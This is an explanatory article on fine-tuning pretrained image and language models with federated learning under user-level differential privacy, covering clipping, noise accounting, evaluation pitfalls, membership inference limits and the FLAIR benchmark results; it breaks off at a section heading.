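# Fine-tuning pretrained image and language models on private user data with federated differential privacy: what the results show

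## How does federated fine-tuning with differential privacy work?

Federated fine-tuning with differential privacy adapts an existing machine-learning model to data that stay on people's phones or inside institutions such as hospitals, while limiting what the finished model can reveal about any one person.

A developer first pretrains a network on a large public dataset, such as ImageNet's labelled photographs or text from web pages. The network learns general features, like edges and textures in images or grammar and common phrases in text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples from the target task. This can change every weight, only the last layer, or a few small matrices added to frozen weights, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

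Public data often differ from what users produce. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, point out that text typed in phone apps is better training material for a phone keyboard than scanned books are. But that text also contains passwords, private messages and search queries, and a rare phrase can identify the person who typed it. Users' photographs are similarly useful for training and sensitive. Song, Granqvist and Talwar (2022), in *FLAIR*, assembled 429,078 pictures from 51,414 users of the photo site Flickr, whose cameras, interests and surroundings differ in ways that a standard image collection misses. The owners had already made these pictures public, but the team still used a face detector and human annotators to remove content that could identify someone, a step that the pictures on people's phones don't go through.

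In federated learning, each participant, or client, computes an update to the model on its own data, and a server combines the updates without receiving the data. The updates can still leak data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) recovered up to 80.2% of other clients' sentences word for word from updates that the server had already combined. The finished model can leak data too, since attackers have extracted exact copies of training text from production language models just by querying them.

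### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of the training procedure. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one protected unit, and let S be any set of possible results, here any set of trained models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

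If ε and δ were both zero, the two distributions would be identical and the model could learn nothing from anyone. A larger ε allows the distributions to differ more. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2, 20 at ε = 3 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a certain woman's data were or were not in the training set, and then inspects the model. Ignoring δ, the observer's confidence that her data were included can rise to at most 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 95% at ε = 3, whatever else the observer knows about her.

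The second number, δ, is the small probability allowed for results where the factor does not hold. Researchers usually keep it below 1/N, where N is the number of training users. Song and colleagues set it to N^−1.1, or roughly eight in a million for their dataset.

The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the model, as long as they don't use the private data again. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, call this property post-processing. A company can therefore compress the model or build a second product on it without weakening the guarantee. Differential privacy does not hide what many people have in common, so a keyboard model can still learn a new slang word if thousands of people type it.

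### The protected unit

The formula doesn't specify what counts as "one unit", and that choice matters as much as ε. Suppose a person contributed 200 photos. Under sample-level DP, D and D′ differ in a single photo, so the guarantee covers each photo separately. Under user-level DP, they differ in all 200, so the guarantee covers whether the person took part at all.

A sample-level guarantee implies only a very weak guarantee for the whole person. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard conversion, in which a procedure that is ε-private for one record is kε-private for k records, and δ grows even faster. For the person with 200 photos, ε = 1 for each photo becomes ε = 200 for the collection. The bound then contains a factor of e^200, an 87-digit number, so it provides no meaningful protection.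 Tighter conversions exist for particular algorithms, but people who contribute more records still get less protection.

In real datasets, the number of records per person varies enough for the choice between sample-level and user-level DP to matter. In the Enron email dataset that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender accounts for two records and the most prolific for 5,049. In FLAIR, the most active 2.3% of users hold as many images as everyone else together. McMahan and colleagues also point out that a person may type the same sensitive phrase many times, and hiding one occurrence does not help if the others remain. Sample-level DP is adequate when each person supplied one record, but otherwise the user is the natural unit to protect.

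The meaning of a stated ε depends on what counts as a user and how D′ is defined. Each device usually counts as a separate user, so someone with a phone and a tablet counts as two. Some papers define D′ by removing a unit, others by replacing it with a different one. Replacement can change a sum of updates twice as much as removal, so the same amount of noise gives a weaker guarantee.

### One round of training

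McMahan and colleagues added user-level DP to federated averaging, the usual algorithm for federated learning. For a population of K equally weighted clients, one round runs as follows.

1. The server draws a cohort, including each client independently with probability q, so that a round has qK clients on average.
2. It sends the current weights θ to the cohort.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data by ordinary gradient descent, then subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended with. The difference, Δ, is its update.
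4. The client computes the length of the update, its norm ‖Δ‖, and shrinks the update if this exceeds a clipping bound C. The formula is Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖).
5. The server adds up the clipped updates.
6. To every coordinate of the sum it adds a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation zC. The number z is the noise multiplier.
7. It divides the result by qK and applies it to θ, either by plain addition or through an optimizer such as Adam.

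In the FLAIR experiments, step 3 meant two passes over a user's photos in batches of 16, with at most 512 photos from any user. Doing this much work locally saves bandwidth. It also produces a large update, which withstands noise better than a single gradient would, and means there are fewer rounds in which privacy can be lost. In step 7, the server divides by the expected number of clients, which is fixed in advance. If it divided by the number who took part, one person's presence would change the denominator and therefore everyone else's share.

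Only steps 4 (clipping) and 6 (adding noise) are purely for privacy. Step 6 depends on step 4 because noise can hide a person's contribution only if the size of that contribution is limited. A neural network's updates have no natural limit, so clipping sets one. Here is the calculation for four users and a bound of 1.

| User | Norm of the update | Scaling factor | Norm after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
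| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

Clipping does not change the direction of any update. If all four updates point the same way, their sum has length 7.5 before clipping and 3.5 after. User D contributes more than half of the length before clipping. After clipping, removing any one user changes the sum by at most 1, whatever data that user holds. With a noise multiplier of 1, the server adds noise with standard deviation 1 to each coordinate.

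A bound of 4 would have left all four updates unclipped. Their sum would have roughly doubled, but the noise would have quadrupled. This is why practice has moved away from trying to keep clipping rare. McMahan and colleagues would ideally have chosen a bound that nearly all updates fall under. Song and colleagues instead aimed for the 10th percentile of the norms, so that about nine in ten updates are clipped. This introduces bias, because users with unusual data tend to have long updates and so lose the most influence.

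A good clipping bound is hard to choose in advance. Adaptive clipping has each client report whether its update fell under the current bound, adds noise to the count, and adjusts the bound toward a target percentile. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, tried this on Google's phone keyboard and found it useful mainly for choosing a value that they then fixed. A fixed bound did as well or slightly better, and a German model trained with adaptive clipping made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds.

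Sample-level DP differs from the user-level version only in that its algorithm, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), clips each training example's gradient instead of each client's whole update.

### Adding up the loss over many rounds

One noisy sum reveals little, but a training run produces hundreds or thousands of them, and the same client may contribute to many. A privacy accountant calculates the total ε for a given δ from the noise multiplier, the number of rounds and the sampling probability. Engineers usually set a target ε first, then use the accountant to find the smallest noise multiplier that meets it.

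The privacy loss of a round is a random quantity, the logarithm of how many times more probable the observed sum is with the client's data than without them. It is high in some rounds and low or negative in others, so over many rounds the extremes partly average out. Adding the ε of every round ignores this and assumes the worst case each time, so 1,000 rounds at 0.1 each total 100. Privacy accountants instead track the distribution of the loss. McMahan and colleagues used the moments accountant, which bounds the distribution through its moments; later accountants compute it numerically and almost exactly.

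Without random sampling, a client that takes part in k rounds can shift the whole sequence of sums by at most √k times the clipping bound, so the run is as private as a single release with noise multiplier z/√k. Keeping the same privacy with four times as many participations therefore requires twice the noise.

Random sampling improves on this a great deal. If the server draws about 1,000 clients out of a million, any given person sits out 999 rounds in 1,000, and an observer who cannot see the draw does not know which rounds to examine. In the calculations of McMahan and colleagues, with a million users and a noise multiplier of 1, cohorts of 1,000 keep ε at or below 1.39 after 10,000 rounds. With cohorts of 10,000, where each person is ten times likelier to appear, the bound after the same number of rounds is 8.49. (Larger cohorts have a compensating advantage, since they dilute the noise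 in the average.)

The privacy gain from sampling depends on participants being chosen randomly and secretly. This is easy to arrange in a data center but harder with phones, which join when they are idle, charging and on unmetered wifi, so the server has to use whichever are available. Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues (2023), in *(Amplified) Banded Matrix Factorization*, describe a realistic extreme in which a round needs 6,500 devices and exactly 6,500 are available. The server must then either wait or use them all, which gives no privacy gain from sampling. The researchers chose to do without the gain.

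### Noise that cancels across rounds

The alternative relies on the fact that, in gradient descent, the weights after t rounds are the starting weights plus the sum of all updates so far. Noise in that sum therefore harms the model more than noise in any single round. Independent noise does badly by this measure because the variance of its sum grows with every round.

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz et al., 2021) introduced DP-FTRL, short for differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader. The server groups training rounds into blocks arranged in a binary tree and adds noise to the sum of the updates in each block. To get the total for the first seven rounds, it adds the noisy sums for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so the total contains three draws of noise instead of seven. But each update is now part of several blocks, so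 each block needs more noise to hide it.

Matrix factorization generalizes the idea. In each round, the server adds a fresh random draw and subtracts part of the earlier ones, using weights it computed before training. As a two-round example, let a₁ and a₂ be independent draws with variance 1, and suppose each client takes part only once.

- With independent noise the server adds a₁ and then a₂. The running total carries variance 1 after the first round and 2 after the second.
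- With correlated noise it adds a₁ and then a₂ − ½a₁. The total after the second round contains ½a₁ + a₂, whose variance is only 1.25.

The second scheme is less private than the first because the noise in round two partly reveals a₁, and so the update that a₁ was hiding. Restoring the guarantee requires 1.25 times the variance in every draw. The noise in the running total then has a variance of 1.25 after round one and about 1.56 after round two, compared with 1 and 2 for independent noise. The two variances add up to 2.81 instead of 3. This gain is modest, but real runs last for thousands of rounds, over which independent noise keeps accumulating.

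Choquette-Choo and colleagues adapted this to phones by introducing banded matrix factorization. The matrix that describes the correlations has nonzero entries only in a band of b diagonals, so one participation by a client affects only b consecutive rounds of the privacy calculation. If every client waits at least b rounds before joining again, the effects of its participations never overlap, and the privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of participations, as before. A phone can enforce this wait itself by storing the last round it joined and staying out until enough rounds have passed. Earlier versions for repeated participation needed each client to return after exactly b rounds, which is impractical because a phone may be unavailable in that round.

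The band also saves memory because the server stores noise for only b rounds instead of the whole run. However, *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that the separation in federated systems is typically hundreds to thousands of rounds when the guarantee is strong, and that each stored round takes as much space as the part of the model being trained. The paper recommends a variant called BLT (buffered linear Toeplitz), which replaces the stored rounds with a few running buffers.

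How much correlated noise helps depends on the task. Granqvist, Song and colleagues (2024) ran federated averaging with independent noise and with banded, or correlated, noise in *pfl-research*, Apple's simulator for private federated learning. On posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, banded noise lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, from 69.1 to 62.5. On FLAIR, average precision changed by no more than a few tenths of a point.

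The best choice also depends on the privacy budget. A server that can sample participants at random can combine sampling with correlated noise, but wider bands reduce the benefit of sampling. On the Stack Overflow task, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that 64 bands worked best at ε = 8 and 9 bands at ε = 1. As ε approaches zero, the best choice is a single band, which is equivalent to independent noise. Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, reduce this conflict by excluding anyone who took part in the last b − 1 rounds and sampling everyone else at random. In their experiments, this did better than the older scheme at moderate and large ε but worse at small ε, which they attribute to looseness in their simulation-based privacy accountant rather than to the sampling rule.

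### Who adds the noise, and who the clients are

In the round described above, the server adds the noise. The resulting guarantee, called central DP, holds against anyone who sees the model, even if they see every intermediate version. It does not hold against the server, which receives each update before noise is added. *TIGER* (2026) considers an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but still tries to reconstruct examples from the updates.

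Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, closes most of this gap. The protocol works on whole numbers, so in the keyboard system of Xu and colleagues each phone clips its update, scales it up, applies a random rotation that spreads the values evenly over the coordinates, and rounds. Rounding can lengthen an update slightly, so their privacy accounting uses the longer bound. Secure aggregation alone does not provide DP, because the server still sees the exact sum before it adds noise. Even when the two are combined, the server must be trusted to add the noise and discard the exact sum. Training was also notably slower with secure aggregation.

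The other option is for clients to add noise themselves. If each adds enough to protect its own update from everyone, nobody has to trust the server, but the noise accumulates. Its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of clients, so the sum over 6,500 clients has about 80 times the standard deviation it would have with central noise. With secure aggregation, each client can instead add a small share of noise, so that only the sum has the full central amount. The server then never sees an exact total, provided that enough clients add their share.

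So far a client has meant one person's device. This is the cross-device setting, where a very large number of clients each hold little data and come and go during training. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are institutions that each hold many people's records, such as five hospitals training a model together. Clipping and hiding a hospital's whole update makes little sense, because this would protect the hospital as a unit when it is the patients who need protection, and the noise required would be very large relative to a sum of only five updates. Each hospital can instead clip the gradient of each record and add noise on its own premises, so that the update it sends out is already private. Because it holds its records in one place, it can also sample them at random and count the full privacy benefit of sampling in its accounting. However, a patient with 200 scans is less well protected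 than a patient with one, like the person with 200 photos, unless the hospital groups records by patient before clipping.

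## How should a private result be compared with a non-private one?

The accuracy of a privately fine-tuned model depends on the pretrained network, on how the data are divided among clients, and on the clipping and noise. Separating these effects takes five measurements on the same test set:

- the untuned model, which has learned nothing from the private data
- central training without privacy, with all the clients' data in one place
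- federated training without privacy
- private federated training from pretrained weights
- private federated training from scratch, meaning from random weights

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Central and federated training, both without privacy | The cost of leaving the data with the clients |
| Federated training without and with privacy | The cost of clipping and noise |
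| Private training from scratch and from pretrained weights | What the public data contribute |
| Untuned model and private model | What the model learned from the users |

If central training reaches 80% accuracy, federated training 74% and private federated training 72%, privacy accounts for two points of the eight-point drop. A paper that reports only the 80% and 72% figures makes privacy look responsible for all eight. An extra run with clipping but no noise would show how much of the two-point loss comes from clipping and how much from noise. Separating them is useful because a larger cohort reduces the effect of the noise but not the bias from clipping.

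How much federation hurts performance depends on how the experimenter splits the data. Few datasets record who produced each example, so most experimenters simulate clients, usually by drawing a random mix of classes for each one from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter α make the mixes more skewed. Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, reviewed 51 studies in which clients share predictions instead of weights. About 38 of these used Dirichlet splits, with α ranging from 0.01 to 100. The reviewed methods beat federated averaging by 1–3% at α = 1 and by 8–30% at α of 0.1 or less, so a federated baseline from one split is a poor guide to performance on another.

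*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) illustrates the effect of pretraining in central training with sample-level DP. It compares a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with one pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over 500 runs.

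| Starting point | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 77.56% | 42.45% |
| Pretrained weights | 98.32% | 97.83% |

With training from scratch, the private model scored 35 points lower than the non-private one. With pretraining, it scored half a point lower. However, the pretrained network was a vision transformer and the one trained from scratch was a convolutional network, so the architecture may explain some of the difference between these gaps. A cleaner test would use the same architecture with and without pretraining.

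The choice of non-private run also matters, because the best method without privacy may not be the best with it. In *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 19 image datasets with 1,000 training images each. Training all the weights gave the best average accuracy without privacy and the worst with it. Comparing each method with its own non-private version isolates the effect of clipping and noise. But an organisation deciding whether to train privately would want to compare the best private model with the best non-private one, even if they use different methods.

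The private and non-private models also need separate tuning, because noise changes which batch size and learning rate work best. Comparisons between algorithms have the same problem. Granqvist and colleagues tuned the cohort size and the amount of local training for federated averaging, then used those values for the other algorithms in their benchmark. They warn that their comparisons may therefore be inconclusive.

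### The share of the gain kept

Let U be the score of the untuned model, N the score after training without privacy, and P the score after the same training with privacy. The share of the gain kept is

(P − U) / (N − U).

Here are two invented tasks.

| | Untuned (U) | Without privacy (N) | Private (P) | Gap (N − P) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 88.9% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 1 point | 9% |
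| Task B | 40.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10 points | 80% |

Private training was more useful in task B, where it doubled the accuracy, even though task A had the smaller gap between the private and non-private models. In task A, private training improved the model by only a tenth of a point, so the developer could have shipped the pretrained model without using the users' data. A negative share would mean that the noise had made the model worse than it was before training.

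The same formula works for perplexity, where lower is better, because both differences change sign. If fine-tuning lowers perplexity from 40 to 20 without privacy and from 40 to 25 with it, private fine-tuning achieves 15/20, or 75%, of the non-private improvement.

Small gaps like the one in task A appear in real results. On Stanford Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, Granqvist and colleagues measured a perplexity of 3.61 without privacy and 3.62 with it. These two published figures don't show how much of the gain from fine-tuning private training kept. It kept 99% if the untuned model scored 5, but only half if the untuned model scored 3.63.

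A result that barely changes with ε can also be misleading, because it may suggest that strict privacy does little harm to performance. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on book summaries, protecting each book as a unit. With ten records per book, perplexity was 27.31 at ε = 1, 27.00 at ε = 8 and 25.62 without privacy. Raising ε from 1 to 8 closed less than a fifth of the gap to the non-private model, so perhaps neither private model had learned much.

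For an image classifier with a new head, it is less obvious what "untuned" means. Tobaben and colleagues set the head's initial weights to zero, which gives every class the same probability, so accuracy starts at chance, or 1% for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Measured from chance, Bao and Bindschaedler's private models at ε = 1 kept 48% of the non-private gain when trained from scratch and 99% when pretrained. If some classes are much more common than others, always guessing the most common one is a fairer baseline.

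Chance is easy to beat, though. Models such as CLIP can match images to class names without any training on the private data, and Tobaben and colleagues suggest using them to avoid the privacy loss. Where such a model is available, its score is a more demanding value for U than chance.

The share is very sensitive to chance when N and U are close. If the private score in task A had been half a point higher, the share would have been 55% instead of 9%. A badly tuned non-private run also makes the loss from privacy look smaller than it is. If N in task B were 85%, the share would rise to 89% with no change to the private model. Publishing all three scores lets readers check for both problems.

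### Why two results at ε = 2 may not be comparable

The protected unit can differ even within a paper. Tobaben and colleagues report results at ε = 2 that protect single images in their central experiments but whole users on FLAIR. The meaning of ε also depends on whether neighboring datasets are defined by removing a unit or replacing it.

Two guarantees with the same ε may also protect against different people. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (Tran, Milanova and Patterson, 2026) uses central DP and assumes an honest server, so its ε covers only what users of the released model can learn. Other studies of low-rank adaptation share this limitation.

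Standard accounting assumes that the adversary sees every intermediate model. Some analyses assume that the adversary sees only the final model, which can give a smaller ε for the same noise. But the ones that Bao and Bindschaedler describe rely on conditions such as a convex loss, which neural networks don't satisfy. Even under the standard assumption, the reported ε depends on the accountant. One numerical accountant in their survey allows 1.5 times as many training steps as the moments accountant, so the ε in an older paper may be larger than the one a newer accountant would give for the same training.

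**The value of δ.** A procedure that publishes each training example in full with probability δ satisfies the definition of differential privacy even at ε = 0. If δ is one divided by the number of examples, it would publish one example on average. Gaussian noise does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, but choosing a larger δ still gives a smaller ε for the same noise. For a single noisy sum, the noise that gives ε = 2 at δ = 1/1,000 gives ε of about 2.9 at δ = 1/100,000.

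Tobaben and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training images in their central experiments. For CIFAR-100, δ was 1/1,000 with 10 images per class and 1/10,000 with 100 images per class. They acknowledge that this change in δ makes some comparisons across dataset sizes difficult.

The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found that δ was often missing or inconsistently stated. It recommends reporting private and non-private results together, at several values of ε, along with δ and the accounting method. It also describes ε of about 5 to 10 as "strong" privacy, although e^ε is about 148 at ε = 5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Only four of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed used formal differential privacy, and these did not report δ consistently.

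**Hyperparameter tuning.** Choosing a learning rate or clipping bound usually means training several models on the private data and keeping the settings that worked best. That choice can reveal something about the data. Tobaben and colleagues ran 20 tuning trials for each central experiment and, like several earlier teams, did not count them in ε. If each trial and the final run had ε = 2, adding them up would give a total of 42. The real privacy loss is probably far smaller, since only the chosen settings and the final model become public, but the stated ε = 2 covers only the final run. Bao and Bindschaedler point out that the privacy budget should ideally cover the search as well.

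A privacy budget can include the search for hyperparameters. *DP-Hype* (2025) has each client test candidate settings on its own data and vote for one, then adds noise to the votes. In the experiments, this search had a budget of between ε = 0.1 and ε = 3. The method works less well when clients' data differ, because the votes spread over more candidates. It can also miss the setting that works best overall if no client ranks it first.

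Comparing single runs can mislead, because private training adds randomness and one run can be lucky. In Bao and Bindschaedler's 500 runs from scratch at ε = 1, accuracy ranged from 40.20% to 45.69%. Accuracy varied much less with fine-tuning, by 0.61 points at ε = 1 and 1.22 points at ε = 0.5, compared with 0.16 points without privacy.

As a rule of thumb, a reliable comparison of two methods needs about 16/d² paired runs, where d is the difference between the methods divided by the standard deviation across runs. Three runs are therefore enough only for differences of about 2.3 standard deviations or more. At ε = 1, that is roughly 1.9 points for training from scratch and 0.2 points for fine-tuning. Tobaben and colleagues used three runs in their central experiments, and Granqvist and colleagues used five.

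Bao and Bindschaedler also simulated a dishonest researcher. They took fine-tuning runs that all used the same method, called the best three out of ten the "new method", and compared them with three random runs. Under one common test, a result counts as an improvement when the two averages differ by more than the sum of their standard deviations. At ε = 1, this test wrongly indicated an improvement in 397 of 1,000 attempts, and a paired t-test did so in 186.

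Picking a favourable seed also breaks the privacy guarantee. The seed determines the noise, so an attacker who knows how the researcher chose it can narrow down what the noise was.

Accurately reported results can also fail to generalize. Bao and Bindschaedler re-ran 11 private training methods and got results consistent with the original papers for all of them, but only seven produced the full improvement claimed when tested on other datasets or models. They studied central training on images and left federated learning for later work.

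### How many clients do the experiments have?

Most federated experiments are far smaller than the phone networks that motivate them. Granqvist and colleagues surveyed papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found 162 with federated simulations. Of these, 142 used 1 to 100 clients, and only 6 used more than 1,000.

Newer reviews of particular subfields suggest this has not changed much. Freire and colleagues reviewed studies published from 2020 to 2025, which had between 2 and 179 clients. The median was 10, and only five had more than 50. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) examined 50 papers on protecting federated learning from malicious clients and found that 24% used the cross-device setting.

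Ten clients may be realistic for a group of hospitals, but having so few is a serious problem for user-level DP. Because the server divides the noisy sum by the cohort size, the noise in the average is 100 times larger with 10 clients than with 1,000. The usual condition on δ is also weak in a small population, since with 100 users it only requires δ to be below 1%.

A poor private result in a small simulation may mean only that there were too few users. To compensate, many researchers add the lower noise that a larger, hypothetical cohort would have, so the stated ε applies to that hypothetical population rather than to the users in the experiment.

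Small simulations can also overestimate accuracy and stability because they often leave out features of real deployments. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) points out that simple splits often vary only the mix of classes, omitting features such as very uneven amounts of data per client and participation that changes over time.

### What does a privacy budget buy against membership inference?

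In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to work out whether a particular example was in its training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the proportion of training examples that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of other examples wrongly flagged. The TPR at a very low FPR is the most informative figure, because an attack that identifies even a few people with near certainty is harmful.

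Differential privacy limits this rate directly. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker would answer "member". If the example was in the training data, the probability of that answer is Pr[M(D) ∈ S], which is the TPR. If it was not, the probability is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the FPR. Putting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also holds with D and D′ exchanged, and for the set of models where the attacker answers "not a member". This gives a second limit:

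TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ) / e^ε.

The first limit is tighter at small ε. At ε = 8 and these false positive rates, the first limit exceeds 100%, so only the second applies. The table shows the highest TPR any attack could achieve with δ = 1/1,000.

| ε | Maximum TPR at 0.1% FPR | Maximum TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.84% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An attacker who guesses at random has equal true-positive and false-positive rates, and at ε = 1 an attacker can do little better than that. At ε = 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may be much less accurate than it allows.

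Tobaben and colleagues tested a strong attack on models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 with 10 images per class. The attacker trains 256 "shadow" models, some with the candidate image and some without, and checks which group's losses on that image are closer to the target model's loss. The attacker can see only the target's outputs but knows how it was trained and has images from the same source. Without differential privacy, and with only the head trained, the attack identified 82.2% of the training images at 0.1% FPR. At ε = 2 with FiLM, which also trains scale and shift values inside the network, it identified 0.3% at the same FPR and 2.5% at 1% FPR.

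If half of the candidate images were in the training data, an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate would be right 99.9% of the time when it labeled an image a member for the non-private model, and about 75% of the time for the private one. Not all of this difference is due to privacy, since FiLM models were also less vulnerable than head-only models when both were trained without privacy. But at the same ε, FiLM and head-only models were about equally vulnerable.

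Both private rates are about a third of the theoretical maximum in the table. Treating the gap as a safety margin would be risky, because a better attack could narrow it. Only the maximum holds for every attack. Tobaben and colleagues trained these models centrally with sample-level DP, so the maximum applies to one image at a time.

Tran and colleagues tried three membership attacks on their federated language models, and none did better than random guessing at any privacy budget. The attacks failed even at the loosest budget, so they cannot show how much extra protection a stricter one provides.

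A model can also resist attack because it has learned very little from the private data, and an untuned model reveals nothing about that data. Tobaben and colleagues found that accuracy under DP was poor with 10 or fewer images per class, the same setting in which the attack identified only 0.3% of images. Low attack rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the fine-tuning gain the private model kept.

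## How much accuracy do pretrained image classifiers lose?

Bao and Bindschaedler's pretrained model lost only half a percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with differential privacy, but they trained it centrally and the guarantee covered single images. Accuracy has usually fallen much further when the photos belong to thousands of real users and the guarantee covers each user's whole collection. The main dataset for testing this is FLAIR, a collection of Flickr photos that Song and colleagues at Apple published in 2022.

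### The FLAIR benchmark

Annotators labeled the main objects in each of FLAIR's 429,078 images, choosing from 1,628 fine classes that are grouped into 17 coarse classes such as "plant", "food" or "music". An image can have several labels, so a model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for every class. Song and colleagues put 80% of the 51,414 users in the training set and divided the rest evenly between validation and test, so the test photos come from people whose photos were not used for training.

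The experiments used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million weights, starting from either random or ImageNet-pretrained weights. Federated training ran for 5,000 rounds with 200 users in each. The private runs had a user-level privacy budget of ε = 2. To save computation, they also used 200 users per round, but with the lower noise that a cohort of 5,000 would have.

The network needed one change to its batch normalization layers, which store running averages of the data that pass through them. In federated training, the server would receive these averages, so the team froze them in the pretrained network. For training from scratch, the team replaced the layers with group normalization, which stores no such averages.

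The main score is average precision. For each class, it measures how well the model's confidence ranks test images that show the class above those that don't. The score is 100 if all the images that show the class come first, and a random ranking scores about the percentage of images that show it. Macro average precision is the mean of the 17 class scores. Overall average precision pools the predictions for all classes, so common classes dominate it.

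| Training | Macro, from scratch | Macro, pretrained | Overall, from scratch | Overall, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 60.4 | 67.7 | 87.6 | 90.4 |
| Federated | 50.4 | 62.1 | 82.9 | 88.8 |
| Private federated | 28.8 | 44.3 | 63.2 | 80.2 |

With pretraining, leaving the data with the users lowered macro average precision by 5.6 points, and adding clipping and noise for differential privacy lowered it by another 17.8. The second drop was 29% of the federated score, compared with 43% when training started from scratch.

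Pretraining raised accuracy by 7 points in central training, 12 in federated training and 15 in private federated training, so it helped most where training was hardest. The gain didn't make up for the noise added for privacy, and the pretrained private model still scored 6 points below a federated model trained without public images or privacy protection.

The overall score fell 8.6 points, from 88.8 to 80.2. Most of the new errors were objects the private model missed. It found 64% of the labels that applied, down from 76%, and 78% of its predictions were correct, down from 84%.

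These losses depend heavily on the noise level. Granqvist and colleagues later reported a drop of only about half a point on the same coarse task, from roughly 62 to 61.5, at ε = 2 with noise set for an assumed population of a million users.

### Rare classes lose the most

The macro score fell twice as far as the overall score because privacy lowered scores most for rare classes. These are the scores for seven of the 17 coarse classes, from the most common to the rarest, all with pretraining.

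| Class | Central | Federated | Private federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 92.5 | 91.2 | 84.1 |
| Food | 96.6 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| Animal | 93.5 | 90.2 | 76.8 |
| Art | 55.5 | 48.6 | 25.1 |
| Fire | 70.3 | 61.1 | 18.6 |
| Music | 39.3 | 15.5 | 2.0 |
| Religion | 21.1 | 7.6 | 0.7 |

Privacy took 8% of the federated score for "structure", 70% for "fire" and 91% for "religion". (The 17 published scores for the pretrained federated model average 59.6 and not the reported 62.1, so at least one of these figures is probably a misprint. The central and private scores do match their averages.)

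The contrast is just as large when measured from chance. "Structure" appears in about 53% of FLAIR's images and "religion" in 0.2%, so a random ranking would score about 53 and 0.2. Private training kept about 81% of the non-private gain over these baselines for "structure" and 7% for "religion". The private model trained from scratch scored 0.2 on "religion", the same as a random ranking, so it apparently learned nothing about the class.

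In the dataset, 87% of users have photos of structures, and 1.4% have photos with a religious subject. In a cohort of 5,000, about 4,350 users can help the model learn to recognize structures, and 70 can help it learn to recognize religious subjects. The noise is the same for both classes, and clipping prevents the 70 from making up for their small number with larger updates.

Federated training without noise had already lowered the "religion" score from 21.1 to 7.6. In a cohort of 200, about three users have photos with that label. The rest train only on images without the label, which probably pushes the model toward never predicting it.

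Class frequency explains only part of the loss. "Material", the third most common class, lost 12.5 points under differential privacy, while "food", the sixth most common, lost 5.9. Classes also differ in how easy they are to recognize from ImageNet features.

Song and colleagues trained separate models to detect only structures, a common class, and private training still reduced accuracy. With pretraining, average precision was 90.5 for federated training and 83.4 for private federated training, almost the same as the "structure" scores of the 17-class models. This suggests that common classes lose accuracy because of the noise itself, not because they share a clipped update with 16 other classes.

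The pretrained model did poorly on the 1,628 fine-grained classes even without privacy. Its macro average precision was 20.3 with central training, 2.0 with federated training and 0.5 with private federated training. Switching from central to federated training removed nine tenths of the score, and the noise added for privacy removed three quarters of the rest.

Of these classes, 1,255 each appear in the collections of fewer than 0.1% of users, or at most 51 people. A cohort of 200 would include someone with any one of these rare classes less than once every five rounds on average. The pretrained private model found 0.27% of the fine labels that applied, and the private model trained from scratch found none.

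A developer who looks only at the overall score can therefore miss a serious problem. A photo app that scores 80 overall may work well for someone who photographs buildings and meals but badly for someone who photographs concerts. This unevenness also follows from the privacy guarantee, because if only a handful of people have photos of something, a model that learned to recognize it would reveal something about those people.

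### Training fewer weights

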